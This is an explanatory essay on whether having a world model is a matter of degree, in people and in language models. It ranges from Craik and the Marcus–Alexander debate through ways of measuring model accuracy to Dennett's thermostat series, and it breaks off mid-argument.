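# Whether having a world model is a matter of degree, in people and in machines

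## What a world model is, and the dispute over who has one

A world model is something inside an agent that represents the state of the agent's surroundings, how they change, or both. An agent here is anything that takes in information and acts on it, from a thermostat to a person. Psychologists, roboticists and AI researchers have used versions of the idea for decades without agreeing on the details, as Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (2025) recounts. The disagreement has intensified since chatbots such as ChatGPT arrived. Some researchers think the language models behind these chatbots have learned a model of the world, and others think they have not. A deflationary view is that every agent has some model, people's models are poor too, and the only real difference is how accurate each one is.

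### Craik's small-scale model

*The Nature of Explanation* (1943), by the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, usually gets the credit for the idea of a world model. Craik treated the nervous system as a calculating machine that can model events outside itself. Farnam Street's article of the same name reprints the book's central passages. In them, Craik supposes that if an organism carried in its head a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions, it could try out alternatives, pick the best, and react to situations before they arise.

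He broke the process into three steps. The thinker translates an outside process into symbols, derives further symbols from those, and then translates the result back into action or checks it against what happens. Quanta Magazine gives the example of a person who knows, without having to try it, not to step in front of a moving train. She sees the train and registers roughly where it is and how fast it is coming. She then imagines the next second or two with herself on the track, and stays on the platform.

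For Craik, a model has a "similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates, meaning that it works the same way in the respects that matter at the moment. His example was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys on levers. It looks nothing like the sea, but it adds together oscillations of different frequencies, and their sum closely follows the height of the tide at a given place. So a model can leave out nearly everything about its object. Craik's concept included machines from the start. He said that this kind of prediction is "not unique to minds", and he listed calculating machines and anti-aircraft predictors alongside Kelvin's device.

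Craik offered this as a hypothesis and died at 31, before he could develop it in detail, as Williams (2017) notes in a book review. His famous sentence begins with "if" and lists the advantages an organism would gain from carrying a model. It does not imply that every organism carries one, let alone every agent.

### State, dynamics and where the model sits

The train example involves two sorts of knowledge. One is the state: how things are at a moment, such as the train's position and speed. The other is the dynamics, the rules by which one state gives way to the next, such as the fact that trains cannot stop in five metres. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes the dynamics as a probability,

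$$p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

which is the chance that the next state will be $s_{t+1}$, given that the present state is $s_t$ and the agent takes action $a_t$. This is the transition probability. An agent usually can't see the state itself. It gets partial observations (a rumble, a pair of lights) and has to work out the state from those.

A model can contain knowledge of a system's state without knowledge of its dynamics. Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, describes a series of increasingly capable examples from the MIT researcher Jacob Andreas, all about the solar system. The first is a lookup table, which stores questions and answers and does no calculation. The second is a map, which gives the state, so a user can see which planet is nearest the Sun. The third is an orrery, a clockwork planetarium, which adds dynamics. A user can turn its handle to find where Mercury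 and Earth will be tomorrow. The last is a gravitational simulator, which can also be used to work out how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier.

Andreas orders these by the questions they can answer, and that is a different ordering from accuracy. A lookup table with a hundred correct entries makes no errors on its hundred questions. A crude simulator might get several of them slightly wrong and yet handle a million questions that the table doesn't contain. The range of situations that a model covers is its scope, and a good deal of the argument about people and machines turns out to concern scope even when the participants talk about accuracy. (Mitchell doubts that the lookup table deserves the name of model at all.)

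Models can also be explicit or implicit. An engineer can point to an explicit model in the system. For example, a traditional chess program stores a table of which piece stands on which square, and updates it after each move. The information in an implicit model is spread across the system, and shows in what the system predicts or does. Early AI relied on explicit models. SHRDLU, a program of the late 1960s, answered questions about toy blocks on a table by consulting a hand-built model of them. Building models by hand didn't scale to messier settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had declared that "the world is its own best model" and given up on the approach.

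Language models bring the implicit kind back into question. A language model is a neural network, in effect a huge set of adjustable numbers, that engineers train to predict text. Given the beginning of a passage, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training procedure nudges the numbers so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. For a passage of three tokens, $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, the probability of the whole is then the product of three such steps:

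$$P(w_1 w_2 w_3) = P(w_1) \times P(w_2 \mid w_1) \times P(w_3 \mid w_1 w_2).$$

After that, developers usually train the network further, on examples of good answers and by rewarding successful ones. The basic objective concerns only text. But text describes many events, actions and their consequences, and Zhu argues that a network that learns to predict text may acquire an implicit model of what the text describes. Zhu also warns that a system can produce plausible sequences without accurately predicting what an unfamiliar action would do.

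Researchers disagree sharply about how far this goes. Mitchell quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who says that text is "a projection of the world" and that a network trained on it learns more and more aspects of that world. She contrasts him with Yann LeCun and Subbarao Kambhampati, who think the networks mostly do something like approximate retrieval from a vast memory. In a 2022 survey, language researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. The dispute has continued through several generations of systems since then. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) describes people who still believe that language models, because of their structure, can never represent the world as humans do.

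### Lenin the mushroom

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, questions whether people have world models, which most of this argument takes for granted. In a 2025 post about people who develop strange beliefs after long conversations with chatbots, *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, he writes that "much like LLMs, lots of people don't really have world models".

His evidence is a hoax from near the end of the Soviet Union, when the performance artist Sergey Kuryokhin argued on television that Lenin had eaten so many mushrooms that he had turned into one. Kuryokhin kept a straight face and used cleverly spliced interviews with experts. Commenters on Astral Codex Ten date the broadcast to 17 May 1991, on a Leningrad programme called *The Fifth Wheel*. Alexander cites Wikipedia for the claim that many viewers took it at face value, with one estimate of 11.3 million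 "audience members". He also repeats a story that a group of party members asked the regional committee whether it was true, and an official assured them it wasn't, because "a mammal cannot be a plant".

This is weak evidence about what people believed. It isn't clear whether the 11.3 million were believers or only viewers. One commenter who says he saw the original broadcast recalls that most people got the joke right away. The story of the party delegation comes from Sergei Sholokhov, who presented the programme with Kuryokhin and had good reason to keep the joke going.

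Alexander's interpretation is more interesting than the number of people the hoax fooled, and it could be right even if that number was small. Alexander argues that a viewer who doesn't believe Lenin was a mushroom rejects the idea because it feels absurd and she expects other people to laugh at her for repeating it, not because she has a worked-out theory of why fungi can't possess revolutionaries. If an official-looking source tells her that the idea isn't absurd, she becomes less sure that it's false.

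But a viewer who predicts that others will laugh is making a prediction about the world, and probably a good one. By Craik's standard she has a model of her neighbours. She lacks a model of fungi detailed enough for her to see through the joke without relying on them. So the example supports a claim about scope (her model covers people better than mushrooms) much better than it supports the claim that she has no model. It also sets a very high standard for having a model, since few of the viewers who saw through the joke could have produced the theory either.

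Alexander first says that "lots of people" don't have world models, then a few paragraphs later says "most people". But when he lists the kinds of patient who might go astray with a chatbot, he describes one group as having "weak world models", which implies that having one is a matter of degree, since a weak model is still a model. The simplest way to reconcile the two is to read "don't really have" loosely, as meaning "have only a weak one". He may also be using the term in two senses. A reader in another Astral Codex Ten thread quotes an older line of his about a "GIANT SUPER-ACCURATE WORLD MODEL TAKING UP 99.99% OF YOUR BRAIN". That would fit the machinery of perception, which lets people cross a room without falling over the furniture, but not their opinions about Lenin.

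### Marcus's definition, and the reply

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, does mean the denial literally, though only for machines. *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (2025) defines a world model as an internal representation of particular things in some part of the world, which must be "persistent, stable, updatable" and, if possible, current. This standard is low enough in some ways that a database of names and addresses meets it. An ant meets it too, according to Marcus, who draws on the psychologist Randy Gallistel's account that an ant keeps track of its position as it wanders so that it can head straight home. Marcus accepts that models are "not always 100% accurate, or complete", but requires them to be stable enough to trust.

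Marcus thinks that language models fail this test, partly because nobody can point to the place where a model stores everything about a given person, or to the procedure that updates the entry. He also points to their behaviour. ChatGPT told a user that the actor Harry Shearer was British, although Shearer was born in Los Angeles, a fact found on thousands of web pages. On another day, Marcus writes, it may well call him American. Marcus's longest example is chess, where the systems he tried could recite the rules but then made illegal moves.

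Marcus's argument from the internal workings of machines is weaker than his argument from their behaviour. Nobody can point to the place in a human brain that holds everything about Harry Shearer, yet Marcus credits people with models because of how they follow a story or a film. If an implicit model is enough for a person, the lack of an explicit one doesn't show that a machine has no model. The behavioural argument has real force, because an answer that changes with small changes of context is poor evidence of a stable record. How often current systems behave like that is an empirical question, and his cases date from mid-2025 or earlier. Marcus also concedes in a footnote that a broad enough reading of "state" might include any sort of model.

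Alexander had replied to an earlier version of the denial three years before, in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022). He argued that people have world models only in the way that they have utility functions, the consistent rankings of outcomes that economists attribute to an ideal chooser. Their "complicated messy thought patterns," he wrote, come close to the ideal when they are working well. To make the point, he asked a five-year-old the questions that Marcus had asked GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. She got 73% right and GPT-3 got 63%, and Alexander asked whether she had "world-modeling ability, or not."

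One child's answers to one short quiz are weak evidence, and the questions came from a critic who was looking for GPT's weak spots, not a child's. Still, the question brings out what the two men disagree about. On Alexander's reading, Marcus takes world-modelling to be a special ability that a system either has or lacks, even if it sometimes works badly. Alexander leans towards thinking that enough layers of ordinary pattern-matching turn into world-modelling, so it need not begin at any particular moment. He put his confidence at "close to 50-50". Marcus responded in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* and answered the title's question with "Probably so".

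Alexander later turned the argument into a comedy. In *What Is Man, That Thou Art Mindful Of Him?* (2025), God defends humanity on a podcast against Iblis, the devil of Islamic tradition, who has been collecting people's mistakes. They get a riddle about the weight of bricks wrong, so they must be matching surface features "without any kind of world-model!" If silly errors prove that a machine has no model, they prove the same about people. Most readers will conclude that the errors prove no such thing. (The post on AI psychosis comes close to accepting the other conclusion.)

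That is a good reply to anyone who argues that a system has no world model because it makes mistakes, but a weaker one to Marcus's definition. A clock that is five minutes slow is always wrong but still keeps track of the time, while a stopped clock is right twice a day and doesn't. Likewise, people and language models both make mistakes, but that doesn't settle whether language models track the world imperfectly or not at all.

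### Three claims in one

"Everyone's model is imperfect, theirs and ours" sounds like a single modest observation. As a reply to Marcus it has to do more work than that, and it runs together three claims:

- The universal claim: every agent has a world model.
- The no-boundary claim: models differ in accuracy, and no sharp line at the bottom separates a very bad model from none.
- The one-scale claim: people and machines belong on the same scale, so that it makes sense to ask whose model is better.

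Marcus already grants that world models can be inaccurate, but he rejects the universal claim, since he counts language models among the systems without a world model. Someone who wants to use human error against him therefore needs a further argument. The argument needed depends on which of the three claims is at stake, because none of them implies the others.

In a hypothetical room, the only agents are traditional chess programs, each of which stores a table of the board. Everything else is furniture, which stores no record of anything. The universal claim is true in that room because every agent has a world model, and the no-boundary claim is false because there is a sharp line between having one and lacking one.

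Conversely, an agent might lack a model. If Kelvin's tide predictor controlled a harbour gate, the pair would take in information and act on it. As the pulleys wore down over the years, the predictions would slowly get worse, but the machine would not stop modelling the tide on any particular day. Eventually the gate would open and shut at times unrelated to the sea. The pair would still be an agent, but it seems natural to say that it would no longer have a model. "Has a model" would then be a vague term like "bald", with borderline cases and no evident cut-off. Vague terms can still have clear negatives, and plenty of men are definitely not bald. A defender of the claim that every agent has a model has to insist that the worn-out gate has one, though an extremely bad one, and the absence of a sharp cut-off doesn't show that.

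A common scale doesn't settle much by itself either. Ice and steam both have a place on the Celsius scale, yet water at ordinary pressure changes sharply at zero. Similarly, a chess program's share of legal moves might rise smoothly as it memorises more openings, and the program might still cross a definite line when it begins to keep track of the board. A shared scale also doesn't guarantee that everything on it has a model. A lookup table containing the answers to the questions that Alexander asked the five-year-old would score higher than both her and GPT-3, though on most views it has no model at all.

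Finally, the universal and no-boundary claims could both be true even if the one-scale claim is false. We would naturally measure the error in the ant's record of its position in centimetres, and the error in a language model's predictions by the probability it gave to the word that came next. Each can be more or less accurate by its own measure, but that doesn't give us a way to convert one measure into the other. Marcus comes close to this view when he writes that language models "far exceed humans" in some ways and are "no match for an ant" in others, since no single ranking can express both judgments.

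## How the accuracy of a model is measured

Ranking people's and machines' models by accuracy requires first choosing a measure of accuracy. There are many, and which of two models ranks higher can depend on the measure, even when both models are tiny and everybody knows the truth.

### One bus, two models

Suppose a bus comes on time with probability 0.8 on weekdays and 0.3 at weekends. Model A gives 0.8 for weekdays and 0.5 for weekends, and Model B gives 0.7 and 0.4. A is exactly right on weekdays and off by 0.2 at weekends, while B is off by 0.1 every day.

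Someone who takes the bus daily will want to weight the errors by the number of days. A's mean error over the week is then (5 × 0 + 2 × 0.2)/7, or about 0.057, against 0.1 for B. For someone who travels only at weekends, only the weekend errors matter. These are 0.2 for A and 0.1 for B, so B is the better model for her, just as A is for the daily traveller.

The result also depends on how the errors are combined. Statisticians often square errors before averaging them, which makes one large error count for more than several small ones. By that measure, B is more accurate even for the daily traveller, with a mean squared error of 0.0100 against 0.0114.

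Plain differences also ignore the fact that the numbers are probabilities. Forecasts of 0.99 and 1 are only 0.01 apart, but a forecast of 1 rules out a late bus altogether, and late buses come. The usual measure for probabilistic models, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, takes this into account. If $p$ is the true distribution and $q$ is the model's, it is

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \ln \frac{p(x)}{q(x)},$$

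where $x$ runs over the possible outcomes, here "on time" and "late". It compares the probabilities that the truth and the model give to each outcome, and averages the comparison over how often each outcome happens. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For a true 0.8 and a prediction of 0.7, the divergence is

$$0.8 \ln \frac{0.8}{0.7} + 0.2 \ln \frac{0.2}{0.3} \approx 0.026 \text{ nats}.$$

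For a prediction of 0.5, the divergence is about 0.193. The error is three times as large, and the divergence is seven and a half times as large. For a prediction of exactly 1, the divergence is infinite.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error over the week | 0.057 | 0.100 | A |
| Mean error at weekends | 0.200 | 0.100 | B |
| Largest error on any day | 0.200 | 0.100 | B |
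| Mean squared error over the week | 0.0114 | 0.0100 | B |
| Mean divergence over the week (nats) | 0.0235 | 0.0246 | A |

Squared error and divergence give conflicting results here, even though both are calculated from the same days and forecasts. A's forecasts are wrong only at weekends, when the true probability is closer to one half, and divergence penalizes an error there less than an error of the same size near 0 or 1.

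In practice nobody sees the 0.8, only buses that are on time or late. A passenger can score a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happened. Over many weekdays this score averages about 0.526 for model B and 0.693 for a model that gives 0.5. The difference between the two scores equals the difference between the two models' divergences. But about 0.500 of each score comes from the unpredictability of the bus, and no model could remove it. Someone who doesn't know that figure can tell which model is closer to the truth, but not how close either one is. The same limit applies to language models, since their training uses the same kind of score on the next token and nobody knows how unpredictable text is.

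### Resolution and scope

So far the bus has had two kinds of day. Now suppose that one weekday in four is wet, and that the true probability is 0.9 on dry weekdays and 0.5 on wet ones. These still average 0.8. Model A, which was perfect on weekdays, is now out by 0.1 when it's dry and by 0.3 when it's wet, a mean error of 0.15. Neither A nor the bus has changed, only how finely we describe the days. This fineness is the resolution of a description, and a model can only be perfect relative to some resolution. (With enough detail about traffic lights and drivers' tea breaks, the probabilities might turn into something close to certainties, and every timetable would look crude.)

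A different problem arises when models differ in scope. Model C gives a probability of 0.8 for weekdays and no prediction for weekends. If we score each model only on the days it covers, C has no error and beats both A and B by leaving out the difficult days. To compare theories that cover different things, *Corroboration and uncertainty* (Eyre, 2024) suggests treating a theory that doesn't predict some quantity as if it predicted it with very large or infinite uncertainty. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the natural equivalent is a probability of 0.5, which makes C identical to A.

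This produces a score, but it treats ignorance the same as a mistaken belief. A person who has watched the bus for a hundred weekends and wrongly concluded that it's on time half the time gets the same score as a person who has never thought about weekends. Eyre separates accuracy from content for a related reason. Without some credit for content, the safest theory would be a true one with almost no implications.

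### From exact equivalence to distance

A bus forecast is only two numbers, but a model of a whole environment covers many states and what happens in each after each action, so checking it against the world means comparing two systems. Researchers usually describe such systems as Markov decision processes, which have a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward, which is a number for how good each step is. Later rewards count for less, by a factor of γ per step.

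Bisimulation is an exact test of whether two such systems behave alike. Larsen and Skou developed the probabilistic version in 1989, as *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently* (2024) recounts, and others later added rewards. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads with the same probability into each group of bisimilar states. Although this definition refers to itself, it can be applied by putting all the states in one group, splitting the group wherever rewards or probabilities differ, and repeating until no more splits are needed. The coherence tests for language models use a related idea, checking whether a network treats two histories alike when both lead to the same state.

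A model either passes the bisimulation test or fails it. If the real bus is on time with probability 0.8, a model that puts the probability at 0.7999 fails, and so does one that puts it at 0.1. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup argue in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2012, first presented in 2004) that this is too strict to be useful, because the probabilities in real models are estimates and a tiny change in one can break the equivalence. In one of their examples, only one of four states can carry a reward. If that reward is zero, all four states are equivalent, or bisimilar, whatever the probabilities of moving between them. If it is even slightly above zero, two of the states are equivalent only if their chances of reaching the reward are exactly equal.

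Ferns and her colleagues replaced the test with a distance between states of one process. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, worked out the properties of a version for states of two different processes, so that one can be the world and the other a model of it:

$$d(s, s') = \max_a \left\{ |R_1(s,a) - R_2(s',a)| + \gamma\, W\big(P_1(\cdot \mid s,a),\, P_2(\cdot \mid s',a);\, d\big) \right\}.$$

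The formula uses the action for which the two states differ most. The first term inside the braces is the difference in immediate reward. The second, $W$, is the average distance that probability must be moved between states to turn one distribution over next states into the other. This definition also refers to itself, and a computer can solve it by starting with all distances at zero and applying the formula repeatedly.

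On a weekday, let an on-time bus be worth 1 to a waiting passenger and a late one 0, and let γ be 0.9. The outcomes "on time" and "late" are then a distance of 1 apart. To turn the real bus's distribution into model B's, we have to move 0.1 of the probability from "on time" to "late". This costs 0.1, and the delay of one step reduces it to 0.09. Tao and colleagues prove that the distance is always at least as large as the difference between the best results achievable in the two processes. In this case it equals that difference, since waiting is worth 0.72 in the world and 0.63 in the model. (Other theorems go the opposite way, and derive limits on a model's error from how competent the agent is.)

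Unlike the Kullback-Leibler divergence, this distance depends on the stakes. If an on-time bus is worth 10 because it's the last one to the airport, the distance between world and model rises to 0.9, although the probabilities haven't changed. The distance also depends on the starting point. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) defines the distance between two whole processes as the distance between their starting states. For a single journey that begins on a Monday, A is closer to the world than B (0 against 0.09), but for one that begins on a Saturday, B is closer (0.09 against 0.18).

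Ferns and colleagues built smoothness into their measure of bisimulation for good practical reasons, so it is not evidence that having a model is itself a matter of degree. They point out that the formal definition of a bisimulation metric also allows a sharp boundary. A function that gives 0 to any bisimilar pair and 1 to every other pair satisfies the definition, although it makes no finer distinctions than the yes-or-no test. To rule out such functions, they had to add the requirement that distances vary smoothly with the probabilities and rewards.

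### Errors that matter to a plan

Most errors in most models do no harm. A passenger who thinks the buses are green when they are red will still catch them. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this observation into a definition. They start from the Bellman update, a standard step in planning. The planner begins with a rough estimate $v$ of how good each state is. For a given policy $\pi$, meaning a rule for choosing actions, the update improves the estimate by looking one step ahead:

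$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[ r(s, A) + \gamma\, v(S') \right],$$

where $A$ is the action that the policy picks and $S'$ is the state that follows. Two models are value equivalent, with respect to a set of policies and a set of estimates, if they produce the same updates for all of them. A model that gets the colour of every bus wrong is value equivalent to the truth if no policy or estimate in the sets depends on colour.

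Value equivalence is stricter than counting only the errors that change decisions, which is how people often describe it. Suppose our passenger could also take a taxi, which after the fare is worth as much to her as a bus with a 0.6 chance of being on time. She should take the bus on weekdays and the taxi at weekends, and both models lead her to do so. Yet neither model is value equivalent to the truth, because B undervalues the weekday bus and A overvalues the weekend one.

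If we count only decisions, the ranking depends on how much a taxi is worth to her. When a taxi is worth 0.45, she wrongly takes the bus on weekends if she uses model A, losing 0.15 each time, and makes no mistakes if she uses B. When a taxi is worth 0.75, she wrongly takes a taxi on weekdays if she uses B, losing 0.05 each time, and makes no mistakes if she uses A.

Grimm and colleagues also show that the usual way of training a model may not select the best one for planning. Engineers normally choose the model with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the data. Even when an available model is exactly value equivalent to the real environment, this method may choose a different one, because it tries to fit everything, including details the planner will never consider. The researchers tested this on small problems, such as moving through four rooms and catching a falling object. They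 limited how much detail the models could hold, planned with each model, and tried the plans in the real environment. Models trained for value equivalence produced better plans, especially when the limits were tight. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), a follow-up, again stresses that such models can leave out whatever is unrelated to the task.

This freedom shrinks as the agent's purposes multiply. In a world with ten states and two actions, the transition probabilities contain 180 free numbers. According to a bound that Grimm and colleagues derive, a model that has to be right about both actions for five independent estimates has at most 100 degrees of freedom left. With ten estimates it has none, so it must match the true transition probabilities exactly. An agent that might have to do anything can't get by, as a thermostat can, with a model that is wrong about nearly everything. Most agents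 fall somewhere in between, and which errors matter to them also depends on where they go. Zhu notes that errors in the situations an agent actually reaches can matter more than larger errors elsewhere.

### Closeness to the truth

Philosophers of science have a similar problem with theories. Most past theories were false, and present ones probably are too, but science seems to have made progress. So some false theories must be closer to the truth than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) points out that, since the solar system has eight planets, saying it has nine is false but much closer to the truth than saying it has nine billion. The view that everyone's world model is wrong, but some are less wrong than others, also relies on this notion of closeness to the truth.

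The philosopher of science Karl Popper offered the first definition of closeness to the truth in the early 1960s. He proposed that one theory is closer to the truth than another if it implies more true statements without implying more false ones, or fewer false statements without giving up any true ones. "More" here means all those the other theory implies plus at least one extra, so the definition doesn't involve counting.

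In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently showed that by this definition no false theory is ever closer to the truth than another. Let X and Y be false theories, and suppose that X implies a truth $t$ that Y doesn't. Since X is false, it also implies some falsehood $f$. X then implies "$t$ and $f$", which is false. Y doesn't imply this statement, because it would then imply $t$ as well. So X also implies a falsehood that Y doesn't. Suppose instead that Y implies a falsehood $g$ that X doesn't. Y then implies "if $f$, then $g$", which is true because $f$ is false. X can't imply that statement, since together with $f$ it would give $g$. So Y also implies a truth that X doesn't.

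Popper's definition can't rank models A and B because both are false. For the same reason, it can't rank either one above a model in which the bus is always on time at weekends and never on weekdays. Smith (1984), in *What is Wrong with Verisimilitude*, reports that philosophers took this result as a decisive objection to the definition. Counting only the truths, as Popper was tempted to do, would mean that adding any claim to a false theory improves it, even if the claim is absurd. For example, "there are nine planets and all of them are made of green cheese" would be closer to the truth than "there are nine planets".

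Tichý proposed measuring a description's likeness to the truth directly, by counting the features it gets wrong. Suppose the weather has three features (hot or cold, rainy or dry, windy or still) and today is hot, rainy and windy. "Cold, rainy and windy" is then at distance 1 from the truth, and "cold, dry and still" is at distance 3.

That works well for complete descriptions, but most statements leave something open. "It is hot" fits four kinds of weather, at distances 0, 1, 1 and 2 from the truth. The average is 1 and the sum is 4. "It is cold, dry and windy" fits just one, at distance 2. The vague true statement is therefore closer to the truth than the detailed false one if we use the average, but further away if we use the sum. Philosophers have defended both measures, and each has awkward consequences. For example, some true statements get further from the truth on the average measure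 when they become more informative.

### A change of language

Miller's more damaging objection, which also applies to Tichý's measure, is that the ranking of two theories can depend on the language in which we state them. As Eyre recounts, Miller extended the argument in 1975 from statements to numerical predictions. The bus example shows how it works.

We could describe the bus by its weekday and weekend rates, by its weekday rate and the gap between the two rates, or by the gap and the halfway point between the rates. Each pair of numbers contains the same information, since we can calculate any pair from any other. The true gap is 0.5, but it is 0.3 in both models. The true halfway point is 0.55, and it is 0.65 in A and 0.55 in B.

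| Description of the bus | Errors of A | Errors of B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday rate, weekend rate | 0 and 0.2 | 0.1 and 0.1 | Mixed |
| Weekday rate, gap | 0 and 0.2 | 0.1 and 0.2 | A is never worse and sometimes better |
| Halfway point, gap | 0.1 and 0.2 | 0 and 0.2 | B is never worse and sometimes better |

Distinguishing natural quantities from contrived ones may answer the objection in extreme cases, but a gap between rates is hardly contrived. Someone deciding whether to move her weekly trip from Saturday to Friday needs to know exactly that gap. Other philosophers have tried to repair the rankings. *The Problem of Verisimilitude and Counting Partially Identical Properties* (Britton, 2004) proposes a solution to the version of the objection that concerns properties.

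Eyre replies that real predictions and observations always come with uncertainty, and that if we measure errors relative to that uncertainty, changing the language doesn't change the ranking, at least in some important cases. This seems right as far as it goes. Uncertainty about the weekday rate affects both the halfway point and the gap, so errors in those two quantities aren't independent, and treating them as separate counts some of the error twice.

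The objection doesn't apply to the Kullback-Leibler divergence either. It compares the probabilities of "on time" and "late" on each day, which are the same in all three descriptions, so A scores 0.0235 and B scores 0.0246 in each. But somebody still has to decide how much each day counts and which outcomes to record, and a passenger who cares about getting a seat would need a different table.

### Similar in which respects?

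Craik thought that a model works because its structure is similar to that of its object, but similarity is just as hard to define. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that any two things are alike in countless ways, so calling them similar means very little unless we specify how they are alike. Michael Weisberg, a philosopher of science, addresses this in his account of models by weighing the features that a model shares with its target against the features that only one of them has. The weights depend on the modeller's purpose.

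Drawing on Weisberg's work, Ladyman and Nefdt point out in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?* that modellers have to trade off accuracy against simplicity, scope and explanatory power. Scientists therefore often keep several models of one system, as climate forecasters routinely do, without expecting any of them to be best.

Ladyman and Nefdt also give an example of accuracy without the right structure. The best Earth-centred models predicted the movements of the planets to several significant figures. Tycho Brahe's hybrid, in which the Sun goes round the Earth, was as accurate as Copernicus's Sun-centred model. Comparing only positions in the sky would not have distinguished the two. Structure starts to matter when someone asks a new question. In Kepler's model, Venus and Mercury orbit inside the path of the Earth, so they must show a full set of phases like the Moon's,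 and the model needs no adjustment to fit them. Similar structure is therefore a different virtue from accurate prediction, and a modeller who cares about unfamiliar situations has a reason to value it even when it doesn't improve accuracy on the data she has.

### A continuum without a ranking

"Models lie on a continuum" could mean that a small change in a model makes only a small change in how good it is, or that any two models can be ranked, with one better or both equally good. In the bus example, the first is true but the second is not. If we turn model A into model B by gradually lowering both of its numbers, the weekday error grows smoothly from 0 to 0.1 while the weekend error shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1. But as long as we keep the two errors separate, we can't rank any two models along the way.

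This leaves a partial order, in which one model is better than another if it is better in some respect and worse in none. A model with 0.75 and 0.35 beats B, because it is closer to the truth on both kinds of day, but it can't be ranked against A. Fine (2019), in *Some Remarks on Popper's Qualitative Criterion of Verisimilitude*, defends even Popper's definition as a criterion of this sort, which economists call a Pareto criterion. On this reading, any ranking should respect the definition, but the substance of the ranking has to come from something else.

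We can rank every model of a bus for a given purpose, such as planning one passenger's trips, once we know which days she travels and how much a late bus matters to her. Someone with a different week will have a different ranking. When people's models are better in some respects and machines' models are better in others, placing them on one scale therefore requires a stated purpose or a set of weights that everyone accepts.

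Even with an agreed purpose, accuracy scores aren't enough to determine what counts as a model. A person who knows nothing about buses and gives 0.5 for every day still gets a score, a mean error of 0.27 over the week. A perfect score can be just as uninformative. Zhu describes a system that compresses everything it observes into an internal code and then has to predict its next code. If the code never changes, the system's predictions are always right but useless.

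A timetable whose printer swapped "on time" with "late" would give 0.2 for weekdays and 0.7 for weekends. Its mean error would be 0.54, twice that of the uniform guess made by the person who knows nothing. By the usual scores, the uniform guess is far more accurate, but only the timetable contains information about which days are better for catching the bus, and subtracting its figures from 1 gives the exact probabilities.

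## The argument that there is no boundary between having a model and lacking one

Even a person who knows nothing about buses gets an accuracy score, so we can't use the score to determine where having a model begins. Some philosophers and computer scientists say there is no such point. They usually argue for this by imagining a thermostat and improving it a little at a time.

### From a thermostat to a householder

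In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) credits a simple thermostat with three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes nothing else to it, not even a belief about whether the heating is on. On a broad definition, the thermostat still has a world model, because a belief that the room is too cold represents the state of its surroundings.

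McCarthy admits that he chose the example partly as a provocation, and that we can understand a thermostat without mentioning beliefs. He thinks talking about beliefs is useful when we don't know a machine's internal workings, or when they vary from case to case. Thermostats measure temperature in different ways, for instance, but the same three beliefs fit them all. He also sets a lower limit by preferring the smallest set of beliefs that would account for what a thing does. For a stone that never changes or does anything, that set is empty. Complexity alone doesn't bring beliefs either, since a car is more complex than a thermostat but it's harder to say what a car believes.

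The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes a series of increasingly capable devices that starts with a thermostat. He credits the thermostat with less than McCarthy did. It has no concept of heat, he points out, because the same control mechanism with a different sensor and output could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. At most it believes that some unspecified thing is too F or too G. Dennett then adds an eye that can recognise shivering people and an ear so that they can tell the device how cold it is. It learns enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it is in Winnipeg in December. Later it chooses the boiler fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer, and checks the weather stripping.

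With each addition, the device suits fewer other jobs. The enriched version would not work as before if someone moved it to a water tank. By the end, we can hardly interpret its internal states as being about anything but heat and this room. Dennett concludes that there is "no magic moment" at which such a device first comes to represent the world. The plain thermostat already has a minimal representation, fancier devices have more demanding ones, and the series eventually extends to people.

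As Dennett adds parts to the thermostat, it registers more kinds of fact, can detect them in more ways, and can do more with them. Its accuracy need not improve. Even a plain thermostat may be right nearly every time about whether the room is too cold, and more often than its owner. The series is therefore a poor illustration of the view that models differ only in accuracy, because its devices differ mostly in scope and in how closely they are connected to their surroundings.

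Dennett, like McCarthy, leaves some things off the scale. In his view, a believer is any system whose behaviour we can reliably predict by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He excludes a lectern, even though we could explain why it never moves by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. He argues that we already knew the lectern would stay put and invented the beliefs to fit, so treating it as an agent gives us no predictions that we didn't have before.

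### One premise, two conclusions

Philosophers call an argument from a gradual series a sorites argument, after the Greek word for heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, so repeating the step seems to prove that a single grain is a heap.

To put Dennett's series into this form, imagine devices numbered from 0 to 1,000. Device 1,000 runs a house as well as a person does. Each device has one small part fewer than the next one up, and the series passes through a plain thermostat at device 50 and ends with a brick at device 0. The argument needs two premises:

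- Device 1,000 has a world model.
- For every device from 1 to 1,000, if it has a world model, then so does the device just below it.

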